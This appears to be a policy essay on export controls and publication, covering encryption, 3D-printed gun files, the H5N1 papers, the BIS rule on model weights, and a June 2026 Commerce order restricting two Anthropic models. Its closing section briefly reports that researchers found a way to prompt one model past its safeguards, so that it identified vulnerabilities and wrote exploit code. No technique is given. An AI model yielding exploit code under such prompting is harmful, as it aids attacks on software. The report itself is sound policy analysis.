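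The companies' best argument was that customers could buy encryption from foreign suppliers. COCOM, the Western allies' Cold War export-control group, had exempted mass-market and public-domain software from its controls, according to Digital Data Security, a New Zealand company that sells encryption tools and so has an interest in the matter. The United States was therefore stricter than most of its allies for much of this period. In 1999 researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Not all were good, but a customer in Germany who wanted keys longer than 40 bits didn't need an American supplier. Officials never conceded the point in law, and Clinton's order had declared foreign availability irrelevant, but foreign competition still affected them because American companies that were losing sales complained.

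The lawsuits probably mattered less than their fame suggests, but they, rather than the large software companies, are the likelier reason the new rules freed publicly available source code. Bernstein, Junger and Karn had sued over such code, while most large software companies kept their source code secret and had much less need of the concession. Fletcher's opinion was also still standing when the White House announced the new policy, and the government risked a Supreme Court ruling that might have limited export controls on other software too.

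The internet made the controls nearly useless against free software but did not defeat them on its own. Netscape and Microsoft still had to obey the law, even though Zimmermann's program was available on a server in Finland. Encryption was also unusually easy to spread. A good programmer with a published description could write a working cipher in a few days on an ordinary computer, whereas someone with a complete description of a frontier model would still need the chips to train it.

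### Did delay serve the purpose?

Some of the controls' defenders would dispute that they failed. The NSA only needed most of the people it listened to, not every foreigner, to go without strong encryption, and most people use whatever comes with the software they buy. American companies dominated the world market for that software, and for most of the 1990s they shipped it abroad with weak keys or, to avoid maintaining two versions, with no encryption at all. Richey made a modest version of this argument when he wrote that without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have had more encryption products to choose from. Eight years of readable messages after the 1992 agreement might have been very valuable to the agency, but outsiders can't say how valuable because its results are secret.

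The delay is fairly well established, but how much of it the controls caused is less clear. People had other reasons not to encrypt. The software was awkward, encryption slowed computers down, and a patent restricted use of the RSA cipher in the United States until September 2000. Adoption also stayed slow after the controls ended in 2000. Browsers did not load half of all web pages over encrypted connections until around 2017, and export law can't explain most of those seventeen years.

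Many web servers continued to accept export-grade encryption long after anyone had a legal reason to use it, because nobody had removed the option. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick some browsers into using this weak encryption and then break the key with about $100 of rented computing. The NSA's public website was among those affected.

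## Export licences for publishing gun files and bird-flu research

When President Clinton moved export controls on encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, firearms and the technical data for making them stayed on the State Department's Munitions List. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by law student Cody Wilson, posted the files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. Anyone with a 3D printer could make it. The company counted about 100,000 downloads in two days.

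The State Department then told Defense Distributed in a letter to take down ten sets of files while officials decided whether publishing them required an export licence. The department considered posting technical data where foreigners could download it to be an export. The arms rules exempted information in the public domain, but the department held that putting data there by posting it online required prior approval. The company complied within days, but by then other people had copied the files to sites such as The Pirate Bay, where they stayed.

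### The case in Texas

Officials took nearly two years to decide which files fell under export controls. The company sued in May 2015, as *The Right to Share Arms?* recounts, and asked for an order letting it publish during the case. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas refused in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2015). The judge noted that the company could still give the files to Americans by post or any other means that did not also send them abroad.

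The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal in September 2016 by two votes to one. Davis (2016), writing for the majority, reasoned that wrongly keeping the files offline would delay the company, while wrongly allowing them online would lead foreign websites to host them more or less forever, making a later win for the government useless. Judge Warren had reasoned in much the same way about the hydrogen bomb in 1979.

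The argument only worked for designs that the company had not yet posted, since the Liberator had already spread widely. It also let the majority avoid the main issue. Export Law Blog's *If It Were Real, It Wouldn't Be "Deemed"* (2016) pointed out that the judges never really decided whether the department could forbid Americans to upload gun plans. The full court declined to rehear the case, *Defense Distributed v. United States*, in March 2017, and a dissenting judge protested that the company had been "effectively muzzled for over three years".

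So the government could keep a publisher silent for years without ever showing that its rule was constitutional. That is probably the most useful aspect of the case for an official who wants to delay a release of model weights.

### The settlement, and the states' objections

In its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2017), the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to leave the Fifth Circuit's decision in place, and in January 2018 the Court did. Although the government had won at every stage, the State Department then agreed to let the company publish, pay it almost $40,000, and finish a rule removing the files from the Munitions List. The settlement became public in July 2018. The State and Commerce departments had been planning for years to move ordinary guns to Commerce's list, which partly explains the settlement. The Trump administration's sympathy for gun owners was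 probably another reason.

Defense Distributed put its files back up on 27 July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle three days later, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the settlement from taking effect. Pennsylvania's attorney general said more than a thousand people had already downloaded plans for a rifle. In November 2019 Lasnik set aside the State Department's action because officials had not given Congress the notice the law requires and had not explained why they no longer thought the files dangerous.

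Lasnik was not persuaded by the argument that copies were already circulating. He reasoned that a file on a public website is more available than one that a skilled user can find in a remote corner of the internet. This is fair for casual users, but less convincing for the foreign armed groups that export controls are supposed to hinder, since they could presumably find the file.

In January 2020 the State and Commerce departments published rules moving most civilian firearms to the Commerce list. Commerce's rules usually exclude published information, so anyone could then have freed the gun files from control by posting them. Commerce therefore withheld the exclusion from any file posted online in a format that is ready to load into a printer or machine tool and produce a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver. Plans in a book remain outside the rules, and so, arguably, does a file that someone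 must first convert.

More than twenty states sued over the transfer, and a second Seattle judge blocked it for the files. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling, two to one, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing this kind of decision about which items are on the control lists. The same bar would apply to a company that sued to have an item removed, so a developer that objected to an export control on its weights would probably be left with constitutional arguments.

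By then the first files had been circulating for eight years, and other hobbyists, many of them anonymous, were releasing newer designs. Defense Distributed was no longer the only important publisher, if it ever had been. Its own files have been back online since 2020. According to Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the company now sends them by encrypted transfer and screens out visitors from abroad. In effect, the export rules require the company to check who is requesting its files.

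### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

Federal export law doesn't stop one American from giving the files to another, so New Jersey tried to restrict such sharing itself. Its attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018. That November the state made it a crime to distribute to anyone in New Jersey, except a registered or licensed manufacturer, digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun. This is ordinary state criminal law and is unrelated to national security.

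After years of argument over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the Third Circuit dismissed the company's challenge in February 2026. The company had argued that all computer code is protected speech. Writing for a unanimous panel, Judge Krause held that code can be protected, but that the First Amendment doesn't cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether code is protected, a court must consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom through it, how they use it, and what, if anything, it communicates.

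She rejected the comparison between code and a musical score that the Sixth Circuit had made in Junger's encryption case. Playing or composing music is always expressive, she wrote, whereas code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She thought navigational charts were a closer match. They convey information, but courts have treated them as technical products that people rely on, like a compass.

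The panel didn't decide whether gun files are speech. The complaint listed a mix of file types without explaining what each one did, and some of the files were plain text about firearms law, which the statute doesn't cover. The trial judge had invited the company to add the missing facts, but it declined. The Second Amendment Foundation, the company's co-plaintiff, complained in *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) that the case had been decided largely on technicalities. That is roughly true, though the plaintiffs could have avoided it by adding those facts.

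The Third Circuit refused a rehearing on 10 April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argued that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. This argument has some merit because the Third Circuit requires evidence that the particular code expresses something, while the Sixth Circuit did not ask Junger for any. New Jersey's reply was due on 11 September (Josh C, 2026, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

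Krause's test would be difficult for anyone who wants to publish model weights, because most people who download weights want to run the model. A university that released weights with a paper, so that other researchers could study what the model had learned, would have a stronger claim than a company distributing a product. Either would have to describe in its complaint how people use the files.

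### The American board and the bird-flu papers

The Dutch government intervened before publication. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, announced that his group had made the H5N1 bird-flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it had rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had sent a similar one to *Nature* in London.

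The US government had helped fund both studies and asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously to recommend against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to publish the general findings but omit the details others would need to repeat the work. The board had no legal authority to stop publication or require changes, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

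Redaction was difficult in practice because some public-health laboratories needed the details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, so someone would have had to decide who could see the full papers. Charatsis reports in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 thought redaction unworkable and urged full publication. The American board met again at the end of March, after the authors had revised the papers and supplied more information. It now backed Kawaoka's paper, and backed Fouchier's by twelve votes to six, subject to some further clarifications.

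### A Dutch licence to publish

That would have settled the matter in the United States. But the Dutch health minister had told parliament on 7 March that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). She relied on a 2009 EU regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The regulation listed the virus and also controlled related technology.

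Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence. Publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for exports, insisted in the lower house of parliament that the paper needed a licence but that this was not a publication ban (Tweede Kamer, 2012). On 23 April the government brought together thirty experts, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of both journals, to discuss the risks. Fouchier applied under protest the next day and received the licence three days later.

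Bleker (2012) wrote in his letter announcing the decision, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, that he had taken account of the American board's favourable advice and the US government's acceptance of it. It would have been hard for him to do otherwise, because Kawaoka's paper was about to appear whatever the Dutch decided. It came out on 2 May.

Fouchier's paper followed on 22 June. In its *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015), the European Society for Virology blamed the export licence for the gap between Kawaoka's paper and Fouchier's. The society may be partly right, but the licensing office took only three days once it had an application, and the American board had also asked Fouchier for changes that it didn't ask of Kawaoka.

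### What counts as basic research

Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. It relied mainly on the EU regulation's exemption for "basic scientific research", defined as experimental or theoretical work done principally to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier said that he wanted to understand how flu viruses become transmissible, which is a fundamental question in virology. He also argued that the paper was in the public domain because his methods had been published years earlier.

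The ministry accepted that the overall aim might be fundamental but said that the individual experiments had practical objectives. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem sided with the ministry. The court found that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). It read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists to stop the spread of weapons. It also held that known methods can produce new results, and that new results are not in the public domain until someone publishes them. The judges admitted that licensing might delay science but gave more weight to monitoring dangerous technology.

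The court was surely right that export controls would achieve very little if scientists could decide for themselves whether they were exempt. But its test is harder to defend, because nearly every experiment tries to make something happen, and if that counts as a practical aim, the exemption covers little besides theory. Charatsis notes that the standard international manual on research statistics has a very similar definition of basic research, yet still counts work aimed at a broad field of future uses as basic.

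The American exemption for "fundamental research" avoids this difficulty because it covers both basic and applied research, provided researchers would ordinarily publish the results and share them widely. The difference would matter a good deal for AI, where most published research is meant to make some system work better. If a government put training methods on its control list, many university papers about them would be exempt under the American rule but not under the Haarlem test.

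Fouchier appealed, and in July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the Haarlem ruling without deciding whether it was correct. The court found that Fouchier had received an unconditional licence and had lost nothing except legal fees, so there was nothing to remedy. It said the ministry should not have accepted his objection and the district court should not have heard the case. It would not give an opinion merely because it might help in future disputes.

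Under the ruling, an author who gets a licence can't challenge the need for one, so only someone whom the government refuses or prosecutes can have a court decide whether a licence was required. In a written reply that October, printed in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015), the Dutch health minister told parliament that the ruling left the export-control system intact and that researchers still had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence.

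### Before the copying and after it

The Dutch government had a chance to stop Fouchier's bird-flu paper. In April 2012, only its authors, two journals, and some reviewers, officials and invited experts had the full manuscript. Fouchier risked his laboratory, salary and reputation if he defied a refusal, and the journal he wanted to publish in wouldn't print a paper illegally. Refusing an export licence would probably have kept the details back for a while. The State Department had no such chance with the Liberator gun files. They had been downloaded about 100,000 times before it wrote its letter, so it could only stop the company that had posted them from sharing them further.

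A large AI developer that announces an open release weeks ahead is in the same position as Fouchier. It has a lot to lose, and officials know where to find it and can act before the upload.

Acting before publication, however, requires somebody to know about every paper that might matter. The European virologists estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 manuscripts a year on organisms in the EU list. It is also unclear what the export was. The Dutch treated Fouchier as the exporter because he could withdraw the paper, and its destination was a journal in the United States. Sending it to *Nature*, which was then inside the EU, might not have been an export at all, even though that journal has readers all over the world.

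Export licensing also covers only listed items. Fouchier was already planning experiments with H7N9, a different bird-flu virus that had appeared in China in 2013 and killed 43 people by that September. He told CIDRAP News that H7N9 was not on the European list, "so this ruling does not apply".

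## The US export rule on model weights, 2025–2026

Until January 2025, the US export control list had no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models, so officials could not require licenses to export them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry, ECCN 4E091, in the last week of the Biden administration. It was part of a regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. The entry remained in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

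BIS had introduced an earlier AI control in January 2020, when it began requiring a licence to export one kind of software to any destination except Canada. The software trains neural networks to identify objects such as vehicles and houses in satellite images. Because that control was defined by a task, exporters could tell from the product whether it applied. General-purpose models have no single task, so BIS instead set a threshold based on the amount of computing used to train them.

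### What the entry covered

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number to decide which developers must report to the government. In the rule's preamble, BIS limited the entry to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", so it excluded published weights from the start.

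The training-compute threshold could also rise. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation, includes a note to the entry. Under the note, BIS did not control a model trained with fewer operations "than the number needed to train an artificial intelligence model as capable" as the most advanced published one. Capability meant an aggregate score on widely used benchmarks. As open-weight models improved, the control was supposed to narrow towards the few models more capable than any that people could download.

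Above the threshold, a company needed a licence to send weights to any country, or to pass them to someone else within a foreign country. BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in Israel and Poland, both close American partners, therefore faced the same presumption for weights as Chinese companies.

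An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization let companies from the listed countries receive weights without a licence. They could store the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, but the storage site had to meet a security standard. The weights had to be stored on machines that held no other organisation's data. The operator also had to calculate how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a tightly defined interface, such as one for asking the model questions. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

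These were sensible precautions against theft, but the rule required them only of companies using the exception or seeking approval for their foreign data centres, not of developers that kept their weights in the United States. BIS also exempted deemed exports to permanent employees of companies from the listed countries, so a Chinese engineer on the staff of an American laboratory could work with its weights without a licence. Without that exemption, laboratories might have had to lock out many of their own researchers, but it also meant that the rule would do little to prevent theft by insiders.

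BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to American export law. A French laboratory that trained a large enough model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in India, and BIS would have presumed against granting one. The same requirement formally applied to a Chinese laboratory using American chips, though it is hard to see how BIS would have enforced it. The claim also covered foreign-made weights that someone had compressed or fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular task.

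Approved foreign data centres could fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25 percent of the operations in its original training. For a model at the control threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is more than is used to train most models from start to finish. The data centres could also let customers query a model over the internet, so the rule did not restrict distillation.

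The rule came closest to restricting the training of new models in the United States in a warning to cloud companies about foreign customers. BIS said that if a provider helped a firm from an unlisted country train a controlled model, the weights would probably end up abroad. A provider that did not ask about this, and apply for a licence if necessary, could be aiding a violation. The warning did not concern American customers.

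### Why training operations are a poor measure

A common estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The three models below are invented.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
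| B | 400 billion | 40 trillion | 0.96 × 10²⁶ | No |
| C, a year later | 200 billion | 30 trillion | 0.36 × 10²⁶ | No |

Models A and B have the same design, but A was trained on 12.5 percent more text. Users would struggle to tell them apart, yet only A's developer needs a licence to send the weights to a bank in Brazil. A developer that wanted foreign customers would stop training a little early to avoid the licence requirement.

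Model C is a bigger problem than the odd results at the edge, which any numerical limit produces and regulators usually tolerate. Suppose that in the year after A, better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third. C then matches A with half the parameters, and a company can export it anywhere. Developers can also improve a small model by giving it more time to reason or by training it on a larger model's answers, and neither adds much to the count of training operations. So a fixed limit covers the first model to reach a dangerous capability but misses most of the models that later match it, which are the ones that matter for replication.

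The moving threshold was meant to deal with part of this, but it also counted operations. Suppose C's developer publishes its weights. A is now no better than a model anyone can download, so controlling it is pointless. But C took only 0.36 × 10²⁶ operations. If that is the number "needed" to match the best published model, A is far above it and still needs a licence. If BIS used the older methods instead, the number would be about 1.08 × 10²⁶, and A would be exactly at the threshold. A company could ask BIS for a ruling, but a note comparing the benchmark scores directly would have been simpler.

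The published models did catch up. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models from early that year. If the rule had been working as intended, it would by then have covered only a handful of the newest American models, each for only a few months.

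### Unenforced, then repealed

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO. On 13 May, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The licence requirement for weights therefore never took practical effect, so there is no evidence of how it would have worked.

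Formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Later that year, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that the Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Companies with weights to export had to decide how far to rely on a press release, a decision that Pillsbury, another law firm, said depended on each company's appetite for risk.

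A rule on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November 2026, repealed the control on model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule removed ECCN 4E091, along with the claim of jurisdiction over weights made abroad and the exception for companies from listed countries. BIS replaced the old chip provisions with new ones but doesn't appear to have replaced the control on weights.

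There now seems to be no general US licence requirement for exporting a frontier model's weights. Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, so a company can't send them to an embargoed country, a party on the government's blacklists or a foreign military-intelligence service without permission. BIS can also require a licence for a particular model by sending the developer a letter. But a developer that has received no letter can probably sell its weights to an ordinary company in Brazil without a licence.

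### Could an export rule cover publication?

Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer needed no permission to put its model weights on a public website, but faced a presumption of refusal if it sent the same weights privately to a single Indian hospital. BIS added a sentence to its data-centre guidelines to say that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

The government could formally close this gap fairly easily, because the published-information exclusion is a regulation. Officials have already withdrawn it for specific technologies, including encryption in 1996 and ready-to-print gun files in 2020. BIS could do the same for weights above some level of capability. Developers would argue that weights are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted, and that the First Amendment protects their release.

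No court has ruled on whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the question unclear and argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is good advice for a cautious legislator, because the protections would give the system a chance of surviving if courts later decide that weights are speech, and would otherwise only slow the government down somewhat.

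How much the government would have to prove depends on whether courts treat model weights as speech. If weights are an ordinary product, the government needs only a rational reason for the rule. If they are expressive but the rule regulates what they do, the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would directly reduce it, as the Sixth Circuit held in the encryption case Junger v. Daley. If they are fully protected speech, the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Very few laws pass that test.

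One argument for full protection, made in a Lawfare essay, is that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be treated as "pure speech" themselves, though the essay's author concedes that this is contestable. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) defends protection for a model's outputs, because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source and because a company makes editorial choices when it selects training data and sets guardrails. His argument can be extended to weights, since a ban on distributing them would also keep people from receiving the outputs. Similarly, the Supreme Court has struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, even though those materials are not themselves speech.

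Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, disagrees, arguing that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, likewise think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On that view, a government could stop a company from publishing a trained model but not from publishing the paper that explains how to train it, and a rival with enough chips could use the paper to train a similar model.

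The better way to distinguish weights from protected speech such as music is that a model produces answers nobody has written, while a music file reproduces something a person composed. It isn't enough that nobody can read weights, because nobody can read a music file either. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes this point about a chatbot's opinion of the Beatles, which everyone at the company that built it might reject. Such an opinion is hard to describe as a message from one human to another. The essay doesn't claim that weights have no constitutional protection, and some researchers do study weights to find out what a model has learned.

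The functional side probably has the better argument when a company releases weights for people to run. A court might still give the weights some protection, if only because it would not want to rule that a whole new medium is unprotected. The government would then have most trouble showing that a ban reduces harm. This would be difficult for an American model no better than Kimi K3, which foreigners could already download, but much easier for a model well ahead of anything published. A rule that covered only models better than the best published one, as the Diffusion Rule was supposed to, would therefore be easier to defend in court than a flat ban.

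### What a ban would involve

In July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 appeared, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), a post on the technology blog Techdirt. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic, which publishes no weights, did not sign. Anthropic said it also opposed a ban, but Masnick thought the limits it favoured would rule out everything that makes open models useful. Neither Masnick nor Nvidia is neutral, since Masnick has long criticised this kind of regulation and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

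A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that openness improves security. It says that thieves can steal closed models, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many independent teams, by contrast, can find and fix flaws in an open model. This last point holds for ordinary software, where a fix reaches most users through an update. It is less convincing for a model with a dangerous ability, because anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using the old version.

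Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own technology without depending on another's. The answers depend largely on whom the ban would bind. A ban on publication by American developers would be the easiest to enforce because there are so few of them, but it would not affect Chinese releases. A ban on hosting would force American websites to remove foreign models, which users could then get from websites abroad. A ban on possession would mean searching the computers of people who had downloaded a model lawfully, and would probably catch universities and start-ups sooner than spies.

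Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the ban should cover modified models, since people fine-tune public models and upload their own versions. If the ban covered only the original release, a developer could leave the uploading to someone else. Covering every version would require officials to recognise a model after several rounds of changes, and hobbyists would need legal advice before sharing their versions.

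A government outside the US that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it regardless of US policy. If a ban stopped American companies from publishing weights, that government would have to choose between an American service that the Commerce Department might restrict, as it restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, and Chinese weights that nobody can switch off. Some governments would surely choose the Chinese weights, which is the strongest practical argument against a ban that covers only American releases. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and would aim export controls at other chokepoints.

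### Licensing a release

A licence requirement would be milder than a ban, because a developer could publish once officials had checked the model. Mark and Scher note that the government already approves aircraft designs, drugs and nuclear plants. The comparison is imperfect because regulators can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug after a mistake, but they can't recall published weights. Safety would therefore depend almost entirely on the check before release.

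Mark and Scher list the safeguards that such a system would need: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden of proof on the government. These safeguards resemble the conditions that the Supreme Court set for film censors in 1965 and that Judge Fletcher found missing from the encryption rules in Bernstein's case. A usable standard would name an ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help, and a test for it; "consistent with national security" would not be enough.

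If the law gave officials 30 days to test a model and then either approve it or go to court, and gave the judge another 60 days to rule, the longest delay before a ruling would be about three months. That would hurt a developer whose rivals are only months behind, but it is much better than the open-ended delays of the encryption rules. Officials could also object, because 30 days is short for testing a frontier model, and people who fine-tune it after release may bring out abilities that the tests missed.

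The government's case would be easier to prove than in the hydrogen-bomb case of 1979, when the judge had to guess what an article might teach a foreign physicist. Officials can run a model, measure what it does and compare it with the best model already published. They would still have to decide how much of the evidence to reveal, since a detailed account of the tests might help an attacker.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could not easily build this system under its existing powers, because courts can't review which items it puts on its control list. A new statute would be the safest course. A licence requirement under the existing statute could still stay in force for years during a lawsuit, as the requirement for 3D-printed gun files did.

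*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a bargain that would avoid most of these legal problems. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, they would get it if they promised to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The paper acknowledges that there may be only a narrow range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the laboratories' business. Because the deal would be voluntary, a laboratory that did not want the antitrust protection could still publish its weights without an evaluation.

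## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Diffusion Rule's entry on model weights was still in the regulations but was not being enforced. That month the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models without using the entry. It sent the company an is-informed letter, which binds only the recipient. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The licence requirement lasted 18 days. Although it applied only to foreigners, it led Anthropic to suspend access for every customer worldwide, including Americans.

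### From the launch to the lifting

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Officials would have up to 30 days to check them for dangerous abilities, mainly in hacking. Taking part was voluntary, and the order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

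Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders a chance to find flaws in important software before attackers do.

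Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the clause. Most reports used the term "foreign nationals", but Lutnick used the export regulations' term, "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents, so the letter probably never applied to some of Anthropic's non-citizen staff.

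Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. He had decided that the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees no longer needed a licence. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*, citing Reuters, puts the group at more than 100 companies and institutions. Fable 5, the model with more safeguards, stayed offline for another four days.

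On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. He said Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

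### Who could use Mythos 5 after June

News reports that week disagreed about the status of Mythos 5. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) said that Commerce had cleared both models at once. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* described the restrictions as "mostly dropped". MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) said that Mythos 5 was back only for American organisations in Project Glasswing. All three are roughly right, because some described the law and others described who had access.

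| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Licence needed for foreign access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Glasswing partners | No |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Yes, for both models |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Listed American organisations | Yes, except for Mythos 5 at the listed organisations and for Anthropic's own staff |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of American organisations, with wider access under discussion | No |

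Mythos 5 stayed limited because Anthropic had decided before the launch not to offer it to the public, not because of a licence requirement. The absence of foreign Glasswing partners is harder to explain. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was continuing to coordinate with the government on extending access to its other partners, "domestic and international", though it could legally have given them access that day. It evidently preferred to wait for officials, who could reimpose the requirement, so the limit was formally Anthropic's choice but in practice a shared one. In November the company introduced newer versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

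### Recklessness or a minor flaw

The order followed the discovery by Amazon researchers of a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal and Politico, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought the problem to officials, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke with Amodei by telephone.

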